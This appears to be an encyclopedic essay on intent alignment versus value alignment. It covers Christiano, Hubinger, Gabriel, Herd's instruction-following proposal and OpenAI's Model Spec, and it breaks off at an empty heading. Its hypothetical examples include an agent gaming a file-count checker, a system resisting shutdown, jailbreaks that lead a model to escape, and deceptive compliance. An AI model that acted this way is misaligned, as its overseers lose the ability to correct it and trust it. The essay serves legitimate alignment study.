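# Intent alignment and the psychology of what people intend

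## What intent alignment means and how it differs from value alignment

An AI system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the system acts, such as a user who types a request or a company that runs the system for its customers. Researchers usually contrast intent alignment with value alignment, which means acting on the right values, whether those are the values of one person, of a group or of morality. A system can have either property without the other. One that helps a fraudster commit fraud is intent-aligned with him but, on almost any view of the right values, not value-aligned. If it refuses, it may be value-aligned, but it is not trying to do what he wants.

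Intent alignment and value alignment both belong to AI alignment, the field of research on how to make AI systems act as people mean them to. The choice between them affects what a developer has to find out. A developer who aims at intent alignment needs some account of what people want, which raises questions psychologists have long studied: whether people have definite intentions at all, and how well an observer can infer them from words and actions. Researchers disagree about how far psychology can help and about the aim itself. Some of this disagreement is verbal, because researchers use different definitions of alignment and so classify the same system differently.

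### Christiano's definition

Most discussion of intent alignment starts from Paul Christiano's definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." "Operator" is his word for the principal. Christiano called this property "alignment" in 2018, but by 2021, when Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he was calling it "intent alignment".

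His model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant is aligned with H, and an AI system that stood in the same relation to H would be aligned too. The word describes the assistant's motives. Knowledge and ability are a separate matter: an assistant who learned everything there is to know about H would make fewer mistakes and be more useful, but would be no more aligned than before. (At very low levels of ability the question lapses. If a system cannot even recognise H or communicate with H, it may mean nothing to ask whether the two are aligned.)

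An aligned assistant can therefore do a good deal of damage, and Christiano lists several ways. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment. It may know too little about the world to foresee a side effect of its action, or it may foresee the side effect but know too little about H to realize that H would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano also allows for moral and psychological errors.

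In one example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading, the claim is true, because A aims to do whatever H wants and buying apples is A's best guess at what that is. On the *de re* reading, it is false, because the particular thing A is trying to do, buy apples, is not what H wants. Christiano means his definition *de dicto*, so he counts A as aligned. He grants that one could defend the *de re* reading, but prefers the *de dicto* one because the *de re* reading includes problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

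An aligned system also tries to find out what H wants in the way H would want it to. Before it goes to the shop, it should consider whether to ask H, based on how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying H would find the question. It can get this wrong too, for example by not realising that H would have welcomed an interruption.

On the *de dicto* reading, the definition does not settle how responsive to evidence a system has to be to count as trying to do what H wants. The fruit example is too simple to show this problem. A system might take "what H wants" to mean apples for every H, and keep doing so after H has sent the apples back ten times. One could describe it as trying to do what H wants while holding a stubborn false belief, or equally well as pursuing apples.

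Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". He thinks it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system, and that it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people have an incentive to maximise it. He considers the phrase "what H wants" to be "even more problematic than 'trying.'" He counts working out what that phrase means, and putting it in a form that can guide a system's behaviour, as part of the alignment problem.

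This last admission fits poorly with the rest of the post, where he says that alignment is the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing, not of figuring out which thing is right, and wants a term that separates it from "understanding what humans want". The most likely reconciliation is that the problem includes the *concept* of what a person wants but not the *content* of any given person's wants. But this distinction is hard to maintain, because a designer who decides whether H "wants" what she says, what she does or what she would choose after some thought also decides much of what the system will take her wants to be.

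### Value alignment, outcome alignment and Hubinger's variant

Value alignment changes the second half of the definition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides value alignment into a technical problem and a normative one. The technical problem is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative problem is which values or principles to encode. Gabriel also separates a minimalist version, which ties systems to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist version, which looks for the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Both versions require someone to answer a moral question that Christiano's definition leaves to the principal.

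Outcome alignment changes the first half. A system has it when it actually brings about what people want, or what is good, whatever its motives. The buyer of apples fails this test. The term is attractive because outcomes are what people ultimately care about. But a system can fall short through incompetence alone, so research on making systems more capable would count as alignment research.

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gives "intent alignment" a third meaning. Hubinger calls an agent impact-aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. An agent's behavioural objective is the goal that its behaviour appears to serve, defined as the goal an observer would recover with unlimited data on the agent and perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The agent is intent-aligned if it would be impact-aligned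 when following the optimal policy for this objective, that is, if it pursued the goal without ever making a mistake. It has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in circumstances unlike those of its training. Intent alignment and capability robustness together are supposed to guarantee impact alignment.

Hubinger's definition avoids having to explain what it means for a machine to "try", and an observer could in principle apply it from outside. It also replaces Christiano's standard, what one operator wants, with what "we" would judge to be bad. The fraudster's loyal assistant meets Christiano's standard but fails Hubinger's, because flawlessly pursuing the fraudster's wishes would include actions that nearly everyone judges to be bad. Two researchers who agree on the facts about a system can therefore still disagree about whether it has "intent alignment".

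*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), a post written in reply, argues that a behavioural objective depends on what the system actually accomplishes, so using it to define intent makes intent a matter of impact. It is then hard to see why anyone should separate the two. The post proposes using the system's internal objective instead, which is the goal the trained system represents and searches for ways to achieve. One commenter welcomed the change but thought it too strict, because trained systems may hold a mix of partly competing goals and rules of thumb. The commenter argued that if intention required a single explicit objective, humans could not act intentionally either.

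A reviewer of Hubinger's post raised a separate problem using the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, a case also on Christiano's list of errors. Her objective is fine but the impact is terrible, so she must lack capability robustness under Hubinger's scheme. The reviewer could not say in what sense she lacks it, and she may be very good at her job. If every disastrous false belief counts as a lack of capability, the guarantee holds, but only because "capability" now includes whatever went wrong.

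### How "alignment" came to have several meanings

Concern about alignment predates the term. Gabriel cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the term to mid-2010s research on the risks of highly advanced future systems, and dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. Christiano, an early user, had originally followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in speaking of "the AI control problem" and had kept "alignment" for the task of building systems that share human values. He switched to "alignment" after some people objected to "control". This narrowed the subject slightly, because control also includes ways of coping with a system whose preferences differ from its operator's,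 such as locking it in a secure box, while alignment means avoiding that difference in the first place.

Academic and industrial researchers then applied the phrase to their own problems. In 2022, OpenAI researchers introducing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, wrote that language models which give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers "are not aligned with their users". Jha and colleagues sort current uses of the phrase into three ideals: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not optimise the world for something people would regret. They argue that these ideals can conflict. Work that reduces a model's false statements helps with the first two, but a researcher worried about the third may object because the work also makes the model more competent.

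Alignment is a relation, so it helps to ask of any definition what is being aligned and with what. Christiano's definition aligns a system's motives with what its operator wants. Outcome alignment concerns a system's effects, and value alignment usually concerns its conduct. Many authors skip the second question. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the problem is commonly described as ensuring that systems act in accordance with human "intentions or values", as though the two were interchangeable. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing the contested word "alignment" with "aimability" (a system does what its owner intends, good or bad) and "goalcraft" (choosing goals that lead to good outcomes).

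### Intention, desire, preference, interest and value

A desire is a favourable attitude towards some state of affairs, and a person can have one without acting on it. An intention adds a commitment to a course of action or to bringing about a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that an intention is not merely a person's strongest desire, though philosophers disagree about what else it is. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person may state or show in a choice. An interest is something good for a person, whether or not she wants it. A value is a standard of what is good or bad and of what people ought to promote. Gabriel points out that, in practice, designers could only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value.

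The distinction between desire and intention bears directly on the term "intent alignment". In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) found that English speakers usually talk about intending their own actions and wanting other people's. In sentences from American newspapers and magazines, what follows "intend", "plan" or "decide" referred to the subject of the verb in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". They also asked 109 college students to fill in a missing verb, as part of a long mass testing session. For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 94% chose a verb of desire. For "I _____ to be back by midnight!", 82% chose a verb of intention. The study is about English usage and makes no claim about what intentions really are.

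If that is right, a user does not, strictly speaking, intend what her AI system does. She wants it to do something, and she intends to get a result by using it. Christiano's definition of "intent alignment" is consistent with this, because the intent is the machine's and he uses "wants" for the human. Other writers use "intent" to mean the human's intent, and ask whether the system does what the user intends. The two usages are easy to confuse, because a system trying to do what a user wants will normally try to work out what she intends.

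### Gabriel's six targets and one folder

"What H wants" can mean several things, and a principal's wants are only one possible target for alignment. Gabriel distinguishes six targets, which differ even in an ordinary office task.

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent, a system that can act on her files without supervision, to "tidy the project folder before Friday's review". The folder contains the current drafts, many duplicates and the test records from the project's first year. She believes a departmental server has a backup of those records, but the department shut the server down in the spring, and the folder holds the only copy. While the server was still running, she always deleted old material from the folder before reviews. One of the test records concerns a test that the product failed.

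| Target | The agent does what... | What happens to the old records |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | It deletes them, the quickest way to a tidy folder |
| Expressed intentions | she means it to do | It moves them to an archive subfolder, so that the drafts are easy to find and nothing is lost |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | It deletes them, as she did before earlier reviews |
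| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | It makes a second copy elsewhere and then archives them |
| Interests | is best for her, objectively speaking | It makes a second copy and moves them to her private storage, where the reviewers will not come across the failed test |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | It leaves them in the folder, clearly labelled, because the reviewers ought to be able to see the failed test |

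The agent that follows only the engineer's instruction has done nothing the instruction forbids. Gabriel illustrates this literalism with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and with an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent that understands the engineer's intention knows, without being told, that people who ask for a tidy folder do not usually want irreplaceable things destroyed.

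Under revealed preferences, the deletion happens for a different reason. Her past behaviour fits a preference for deleting old files and a preference for deleting spare copies equally well. Both led to the same action while the server was running, but they now lead to opposite ones, and the agent can't determine from her past choices which preference she had. Using her informed preferences would correct her false belief about the backup, but it might not save the records. If she learned that they were the only trace of the failed test, she might want even more to delete them. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including a harmful one.

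The last two rows are the most open to argument. Someone who counts honest dealing among the engineer's interests, or who thinks a concealed failure would eventually harm her, will see less difference between them. But they still differ in principle, because something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it, as in Gabriel's example of theft.

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, shortens the list to four levels: instruction, intention, preference and value. Christiano's "what H wants" seems to rule out the bare instruction at one end of the longer list and objective interests and morality at the other, and to leave open the choice among the three levels in between. In this case an assistant aligned in his sense might not need to choose, because it could ask her. The considerations he gives for when to ask all favour asking here, since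 the loss would be permanent, the evidence about her wishes is mixed, and she could answer in a few seconds if told that these are the only copies and asked whether to archive them.

### Trying and succeeding

Gabriel phrases all six targets in terms of what the agent *does*. Replacing "does" with "tries to do" makes each a statement about motive, so whether a system is trying is a separate question from whether it succeeds. The table below assumes the engineer wants the archived folder and shows each combination of trying and succeeding.

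| | She gets what she wants | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is trying to do what she wants** | Good service: it archives the records. | A misunderstanding: it thinks that "tidy" covers deletion and that the server still has a backup, and it deletes them. |
| **The agent is not trying to do what she wants** | A lucky result: it is after a high score from an automatic checker that counts loose files, and moving the records to a subfolder happens to raise the score. | A betrayal: it understands that she wants the records kept, and deletes them because the checker rewards a smaller folder. |

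Intent alignment is the top row and outcome alignment is the left-hand column. The engineer finds the records missing from the folder whether the agent misunderstood her or betrayed her. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues on these grounds that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He also warns that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed, and that anyone who picks among these after the damage is done can describe almost any damage as unintended. His remedy comes from negligence law, where a court judges an action by what the person could have known at the time. In the engineer's case, that means establishing what she wanted when she typed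 the request, then looking for evidence of what the agent took her to want when it deleted the records.

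## The case for aiming AI at what people intend

The engineer loses her test records whether the agent misunderstood her or betrayed her, but she can do more about a misunderstanding. If she explains that the old server is gone and that "tidy" does not cover deleting, an agent that is trying to do what she wants will act differently next time. An agent that deleted the records to get a higher score already knew that she wanted them, so telling it again will not change how it acts. Much of the case for intent alignment depends on this difference. Supporters argue that developers should first get a system to try to do what its principal wants, because the principal can then use the system's help to fix its other faults.

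### Christiano's reasons for a narrow definition

In one sentence of *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano says he leaves other problems out of his definition because they are less urgent and probably need different techniques. He doesn't argue for these reasons there, but his examples suggest how the argument might go.

In his AXRP (2021) interview, he expects AI systems to do everything people now do for one another. His stereotypical bad case is a system that works against humanity because it wants the distant future to contain a lot of paperclips, while people want to flourish. Better information would only help such a system get more paperclips, but it would help the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems that understand their customers, so ordinary progress should reduce this second kind of mistake even without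 work by alignment researchers. There is no similar guarantee that progress will fix a system's motives.

The techniques differ because the two faults show up differently in tests. A developer can check whether a system knows that H prefers oranges by asking it and comparing its answer with H's. The same test reveals little about motives, because a helpful system and a hostile one pretending to be helpful would both answer "oranges".

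Intent alignment is a research programme with a limited scope. Christiano separates a system's motives from its competence. Researchers could instead divide the work by first defining the behaviour they want from an AI system and then finding a way to produce it, but defining that behaviour would require them to say what people want in every situation the system might meet. Christiano also sets aside moral philosophy, and he leaves the question of who should be a powerful system's principal to politics and law. He does not claim that solving the motive problem would be enough for AI to turn out well.

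The programme depends on Christiano's loose definition matching some sharper concept, as he expects it to, though researchers may recognise that concept only after they have made significant progress. If trying to do what someone wants and knowing what they want are as separable in machines as they seem to be in a human assistant, he has isolated a real problem. But the system that keeps buying apples however often H returns them suggests that the two may not be so separable in machines.

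### Herd's argument from correctable errors

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) asks what goal developers should give the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and directs its own learning. Herd thinks value alignment would be the better result if developers could achieve it. But he expects that it would be harder and riskier to attempt first, and that developers will attempt something else anyway.

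A developer aiming at value alignment would be building what Herd calls a sovereign AGI, which acts on its own values without waiting for orders. The developer would have to specify those values precisely enough to guide the system far into the future, and Herd thinks people are nowhere near knowing what they want that far ahead. They do know some of what they want in the near term, and a system that follows instructions would let them start with that and work out the rest over time.

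It would also give them a chance to catch mistakes. *Intent alignment as a stepping stone to value alignment*, which Herd published later in 2024, describes an AGI that has decided to cure cancer by eliminating humans. If it is not yet powerful enough to do this at once, its principal will probably be able to ask what the plan is and call it off. A system that follows instructions will then stop, whereas a sovereign system that had reached the same plan from slightly mistaken values would have no such reason to.

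Herd wants principals to use this property from the start. They would instruct the AGI to tell them the truth, to check with them before doing anything consequential and to review its plans for likely effects. They would also ask it how it would interpret various commands and how its alignment might go wrong, and study its internal workings to see whether its answers are true. They would repeat all of this as the system became more capable. If it follows instructions even roughly, each round should reveal errors that the principals can correct before the next.

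Herd describes the result as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts out roughly aligned tends to become better aligned. Value alignment may have a basin too, since a system that roughly shared human values might want to understand them better. But Herd thinks the basin is wider for a system that follows instructions, because its principal can also tell it to explain its motives or shut down for repairs.

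The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much error each goal can tolerate. If a system optimises the world extremely hard for some long-term outcome, even a minor flaw in the goal may be a serious problem. Safe instruction following tolerates more error because it doesn't require the system to have such long-term goals. *Giving AIs safe motivations* adds that the instructions need not be very clever. Sabotage, harming people and attempts to take over the world clearly violate most reasonable instructions, so a principal can rule them out without a theory of human values.

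Each of these arguments assumes that the system already gives its instructions real weight. Herd accepts that his method fails if the AGI won't try to do what its principal wants, or if it is fundamentally deceptive. Ordering a system to be honest won't work if it is only pretending to follow orders. So correctability can help a developer improve a system that is already roughly aligned, but it can't produce that initial alignment.

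Herd's scheme also takes time. He assumes that AGI will need months or years to get from near-human to superhuman ability. He thinks this slow change is likely, and accepts that the scheme would be much less workable if the change were fast. He also relies on language models already understanding people well, and estimates, without giving a source, that they grasp what a person means more than 90% of the time. Even if he is right, they could still misunderstand nearly one time in ten. That would be a great many mistakes for a system with real power, which is why the checking matters so much to his argument.

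### Goals that point to someone else's goals

Herd suggests building an AI whose goal is a pointer to someone else's goals. A common objection is that a truly capable mind would have goals of its own and would not just do what someone else wants. Herd replies that this intuition comes from the minds we know. No human wants above all to do what another person wants, but Herd sees nothing incoherent in a mind that does.

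In programming, a pointer records where a piece of data is stored, so a program that follows it always finds the current version, whereas a copy goes out of date when the original changes. Developers could try to copy human values into an AGI, but any error in the copy would then be an error in what the AGI wants. They could instead give it a pointer to its principal's wishes, which would implement Christiano's *de dicto* reading. An error about those wishes would then be a mistaken belief, which the AGI would have a reason to correct.

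Herd also uses the pointer to answer an old difficulty about corrigibility, which means letting people correct or shut down a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term in AI research, used it for an agent that has its own goals but still allows this. Herd agrees with Yudkowsky that this combination is unnatural, because an agent that firmly wants to achieve something has a reason to avoid any change that would make it stop trying. An agent whose deepest goal is to do what its principal says does not face that conflict, at least in theory. Herd credits Max Harms with the fullest analysis of corrigibility as an AI's only goal.

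Herd prefers a narrower pointer than "what she wants", and calls his version "do what I mean and check". The system learns what people tend to mean by the things they say, does what its principal meant, and checks first when the matter is important. It does not try to work out what its principal wants in any deep sense. Herd doesn't even want it to aim at being helpful, because the system would then decide what counts as help.

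His model is a good employee. If the boss asks her to raise sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers from the company's other products, because she recognises he might not want that. If he tells her to set up a European division, she brings him possible plans rather than committing the whole budget to one, even if she is sure it would work, because that would limit what he could ask her to do later. And even if she is certain that he deeply wants a holiday, she doesn't arrange a month's cover for him without asking.

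The holiday example shows most clearly how Herd's proposal differs from a system that acts on its own theory of what someone wants. It distinguishes the proposal less clearly from Christiano's, because Christiano's aligned assistant also asks its principal about her preferences when she would want to be asked, and most bosses would want to be asked about a month's absence. If an assistant were sure that its principal would rather not be asked, Christiano's definition would allow it to go ahead, but Herd's proposal would still require it to check.

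### The problems Herd finds in his own proposal

By 2025 Herd had become less confident that instruction following would be easy to achieve, but more confident that developers would try it. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes four difficulties that would remain even if a developer basically succeeded in making instruction following a system's main goal.

The most direct threat to correctability is that current training teaches models to carry out the last instruction they received. A capable system that cared above all about fetching coffee, for example, would have a reason to resist being shut down or given another task, because either would stop it from delivering the coffee. Herd's best remedy is to make the system care most about following the *next* instruction, but it would still have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't follow instructions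 once it is switched off. He therefore suggests a ranked list of standing orders. The system's first priority would be to shut down if told to, its second to stay open to new instructions, and its third to carry out the current one.

Herd says this feels uncomfortably like a clumsy hack. He still thinks developers might use it, since current language models are fairly good at ranking several goals. The priorities on the list are right, but the list is itself an instruction, so it protects the principal only if the system already gives standing orders more weight than its current task.

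Herd says he has no good solutions to the problem of who the principal is, though he doubts that this will stop anyone. A system has to recognise its principal and detect impostors, and it needs some rule for what to do when members of a group disagree or when the principal dies. He worries more about jailbreaking, which means using specially designed prompts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Training that puts more emphasis on following instructions could make a system more likely to follow *anyone's* instructions, including a stranger's order to escape and put that stranger in charge. Developers could limit access to powerful systems and use a second system to watch for suspicious prompts, but Herd expects even several layers of protection to be imperfect.

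Another difficulty is that developers train models to predict text, solve hard problems and refuse harmful requests as well as to follow instructions. Herd worries that a system with such a mixture of aims, if it can remember its own conclusions, may reason about how its aims fit together, store the answer and act on it from then on. This would in effect change its alignment. He would expect a system whose only aim was following instructions to settle on that aim, but he finds the result much harder to predict when several aims conflict. The only remedy he offers is to make instruction following the strongest aim.

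A commenter on the post drew the opposite lesson from refusal training, arguing that it gives a model little more than a reflex and that no list of forbidden actions can cover all the ways a request might harm other people. In the commenter's view, the model will have to weigh the consequences for others, which requires understanding human values and applying them well. Herd replied that he had assumed developers would put instructions ahead of a model's moral scruples, but he agreed that they might try a mixture, and that the values could come to dominate by accident or on purpose. He still thought the loss of corrigibility was a large enough drawback that developers would try to avoid it. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how soon a system needs good values of its own.

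A system that follows instructions is still only as safe as the people who give them, who may be foolish or malicious. Herd thinks this problem gets worse as more people control such systems, and he hopes governments will limit their number, as the United States and Russia once cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. This problem is also the main reason he does not want intent alignment to be permanent.

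### Intent alignment as a step towards value alignment

In several replies to Herd's earlier essay, readers accepted that intent alignment was easier but argued that researchers should not give up on value alignment, and he came to agree. In the stepping-stone post, he argues that someone sufficiently malevolent would eventually gain control of an obedient AGI, so people would have to take power out of human hands before then. His final goal is therefore a superintelligent system with good values, and the obedient system is a way to get there.

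Herd's plan is for the people who control an AGI more intelligent than themselves to have it solve value alignment, and to hand over control only when they are fairly certain that the solution works. A developer who tried for value alignment straight away would have to get it nearly right with human researchers alone. Under Herd's plan, those researchers have the easier task of building a system that follows instructions well enough to help solve value alignment.

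One commenter objected that solving the problem in theory would not help if somebody else's obedient AGI had already taken control of the world. Herd agreed that the plan requires limits on the spread of AGI. Asked whether this meant international agreements backed by force and a hard ban on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, he said he pretty much agreed, though he placed the ban well in the future. The commenter also doubted that "human values" are definite enough to align a system with. Herd answered that anything close to common human preferences would be good enough for him.

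The handover is a further weakness in Herd's plan. He expects developers to choose instruction following partly because it lets them keep control, which he thinks they want. The plan later requires the same people to use their obedient system to build one that no longer obeys them. They might do it because they fear what a rival would do with a similar system, or because their AGI gave them good advice. But nothing in the technical proposal makes them do it, and the longer the first stage lasts, the more they have to give up.

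Herd is comparing two ways of building AGI, and he does not call this one a great plan. He writes that in an easier world, people would stop developing AGI until they were ready to do it wisely. Someone can accept his comparison and still think that both ways are too dangerous.

### How OpenAI's Model Spec handles what users want

Herd also predicted that developers would choose this target, and OpenAI's published policy largely adopts it. In 2022, the year of InstructGPT, the company said its alignment research aimed to make AI that was aligned with human values and followed human intent. It has since had to say which of the two takes priority when a user wants something objectionable. It does so in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, first published in 2024 and last revised in August 2026.

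The introduction to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company wants its models to be useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", a ranking of instructions by source, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

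OpenAI gives a different reason from Herd, who argues that people can correct an obedient system's mistakes. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. Its objection is that one company should not make so many moral decisions for everyone else, and this would still apply if developers knew exactly how to give a system whatever values they chose.

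OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five levels in the chain of command: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from developers, the businesses and programmers who build products on the models, outrank those from the products' users. Guidelines are defaults, such as tone, that a user can change without saying so explicitly. However, a user who wants the model to depart from its default of being truthful and objective has to ask outright.

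Most advice on working out what a user wants deals with instructions that leave something unspecified. OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may act only where the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, intermediate goals and costs. The agent should choose reversible actions over irreversible ones and tell the user about any it cannot reverse. It may sometimes treat instructions it finds in a tool's output, such as a web page, as authoritative if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. In the engineer's case, these principles favour moving her files to the archive subfolder over deleting them. The agent can make this choice without a theory of what she really wants, because it can move the files back.

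A small set of hard rules overrides users' wishes. According to OpenAI, these rules mostly forbid a model from contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking the law, or undermining the chain of command. A model should refuse to help make a bomb, but it should write a business plan for a tobacco company if someone asks for one. Under the Model Spec, insisting on discussing the ethics of the business first is a violation. A model that acted on its own view of the right values might well hesitate to write the plan.

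So the policy is close to intent alignment but not a pure case of it. If the user is the principal, the hard rules are limits that OpenAI has added to protect other people and, to some extent, itself, since one stated aim of the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. If OpenAI is the principal, a model that refuses to help with the bomb is still doing what its principal wants, and it serves users because OpenAI wants it to. The chain of command also settles one of Herd's questions, which is what a system should do when the people instructing it disagree. But it doesn't provide a way to recognise an impostor, and the model still obeys some instructions and refuses others, a mixture he finds hard to predict.

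OpenAI does not expect rules to always be enough. It writes that as AI systems become more autonomous, trust in them will depend increasingly on broader skills, including tracking what a user intends over time and reasoning well about human values. It also argues that even a very intelligent model could not work out the right behaviour from an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make.

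The Model Spec also describes how models should behave, whereas intent alignment in Christiano's sense is about what they are trying to do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the document. OpenAI interprets the results as a real and broad improvement over time, but acknowledges that the comparison slightly favours newer models because it applies more recent policies to older ones. It also warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model that had only learned what its testers reward could do as well on these tests as one trying to do what its users want.

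## The case for aiming AI at values, norms or interests instead

OpenAI's models refuse to help make a bomb because doing what a user wants is sometimes wrong. Critics of intent alignment often begin with cases like this, but they have other worries too. Some think nobody yet knows which goals are good enough to give a very powerful system. Others expect that a system serving people's intentions would end up changing those intentions, or think that people's wants are the wrong target.

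### People can intend harm

Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on systems that understand what people mean by their instructions, but he doesn't want them to stop there. A person's intention may be based on false information or bad reasoning, or she may intend to harm someone, for example by defrauding them. Understanding her intention better doesn't solve these problems, because the system would still do what she intends.

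People also usually form only partial plans and fill in the details as they go. A system that acts much faster than they do will reach choices they have not thought about yet, so it will need a way to decide that doesn't depend on their having an intention.

Aiming AI at the preferences behind people's intentions also has problems. Some people want others to fail, or want to control what others do in private. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want very little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A system that gave them only what they wanted would help keep their opportunities limited.

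He therefore proposes that people direct AI systems within the limits of moral principles. For example, John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed this principle would book the fraudster's holiday but not help with the fraud.

Somebody still has to choose the principles. Gabriel calls this problem political rather than metaphysical, and looks for principles that people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about morality. He doesn't think the solution is to find the true moral theory and program it into machines, because he doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even if one were, its supporters could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different values. Building the theory into powerful systems would mean imposing it on people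 who reject it.

Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for ones that people already support for different reasons, and human rights are the obvious candidate. A religious believer and a utilitarian can both oppose torture, one because life is sacred and the other because torture causes suffering. But the rights with the widest support mostly prohibit actions and give little guidance on which goals to pursue. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. More of the documents came from private companies than from any other type of source, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

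Another way to choose values for AI is to ask what people would choose from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off. People could also vote, which would give the result a legitimacy that a thought experiment lacks. But social choice theorists have proved that every method of combining individual rankings breaks at least one seemingly reasonable condition. Gabriel thinks developers could combine these approaches, and does not claim that any of them has produced a finished list of values.

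Defenders of intent alignment can accept nearly all of this, since Christiano leaves the choice of principal to politics and law. Societies mostly deal with bad intentions by punishing the people who act on them, and don't expect tools to judge their owners. But the comparison with ordinary tools fits AI less well. Someone planning a large crime usually needs accomplices, who can refuse or go to the police. A capable AI that does whatever its principal wants would remove that obstacle.

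Harm to others does not require a malicious principal either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* points out that a system can work well, and be open about how it works, while serving one group at the expense of another. Other faults can make this worse, as in predictive policing, even if the police intend no harm. These systems rely on biased records of past arrests, which conceal differences in what developers, the police and the people in the data know. The communities most affected also have the least opportunity to correct the systems.

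Good values would not prevent every harm of this kind. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who would normally give up on a target because it runs unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the software to them, interprets some logs and adapts existing code, and the attack becomes feasible. Each request looks permissible by itself. A system with excellent values might grant all of them because it does not know enough about the people asking.

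### Whether intent alignment could make things worse

Some critics go further and argue that solving intent alignment first could increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. They want researchers to work first on societal alignment, in which AI systems follow values that a whole society has chosen through democratic deliberation. People, not AI systems, would run the deliberation and the institutions that resolve conflicts, and developers would update the AI systems as the results changed.

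They argue that intent-aligned AGIs would pursue conflicting goals, because different people want different things. People who had such systems would gain a great deal of power over those who did not, and early advantages would probably grow. These people would then have a reason to obstruct any attempt to bind AI to the values of society as a whole, since it would take away some of their power. On this view, solving intent alignment first brings societal alignment no closer and creates a group of people with the motive and the means to prevent it.

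One reply is that a great deal depends on who gets the first system. A careful and altruistic team could use an intent-aligned AGI to speed up its own moral thinking, then put its conclusions into practice. The critics instead expect several powerful groups with no particular interest in moral philosophy to control AGI, a situation somewhere between one thoughtful owner and a wide, balanced distribution. They rank the risks without estimating their size, and both sides rely mostly on reasoning about how people with power behave. But the critics' worry does apply directly to Herd's plan, which needs the people in control of an obedient AGI to give up that control later.

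The critics' argument is weaker where it treats the two kinds of alignment as separate technical projects. A system meant to follow a society's values could also just pretend to follow them, so its developers would face Christiano's problem again, with society as the principal. Research into how to give a system the intended motives therefore looks necessary for both kinds of alignment. The case for putting societal alignment first is stronger as an objection to *releasing* intent-aligned systems before there are rules for their use. The critics could answer that nobody will be able to hold back the release once the method is known.

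### Nobody knows which goals are right

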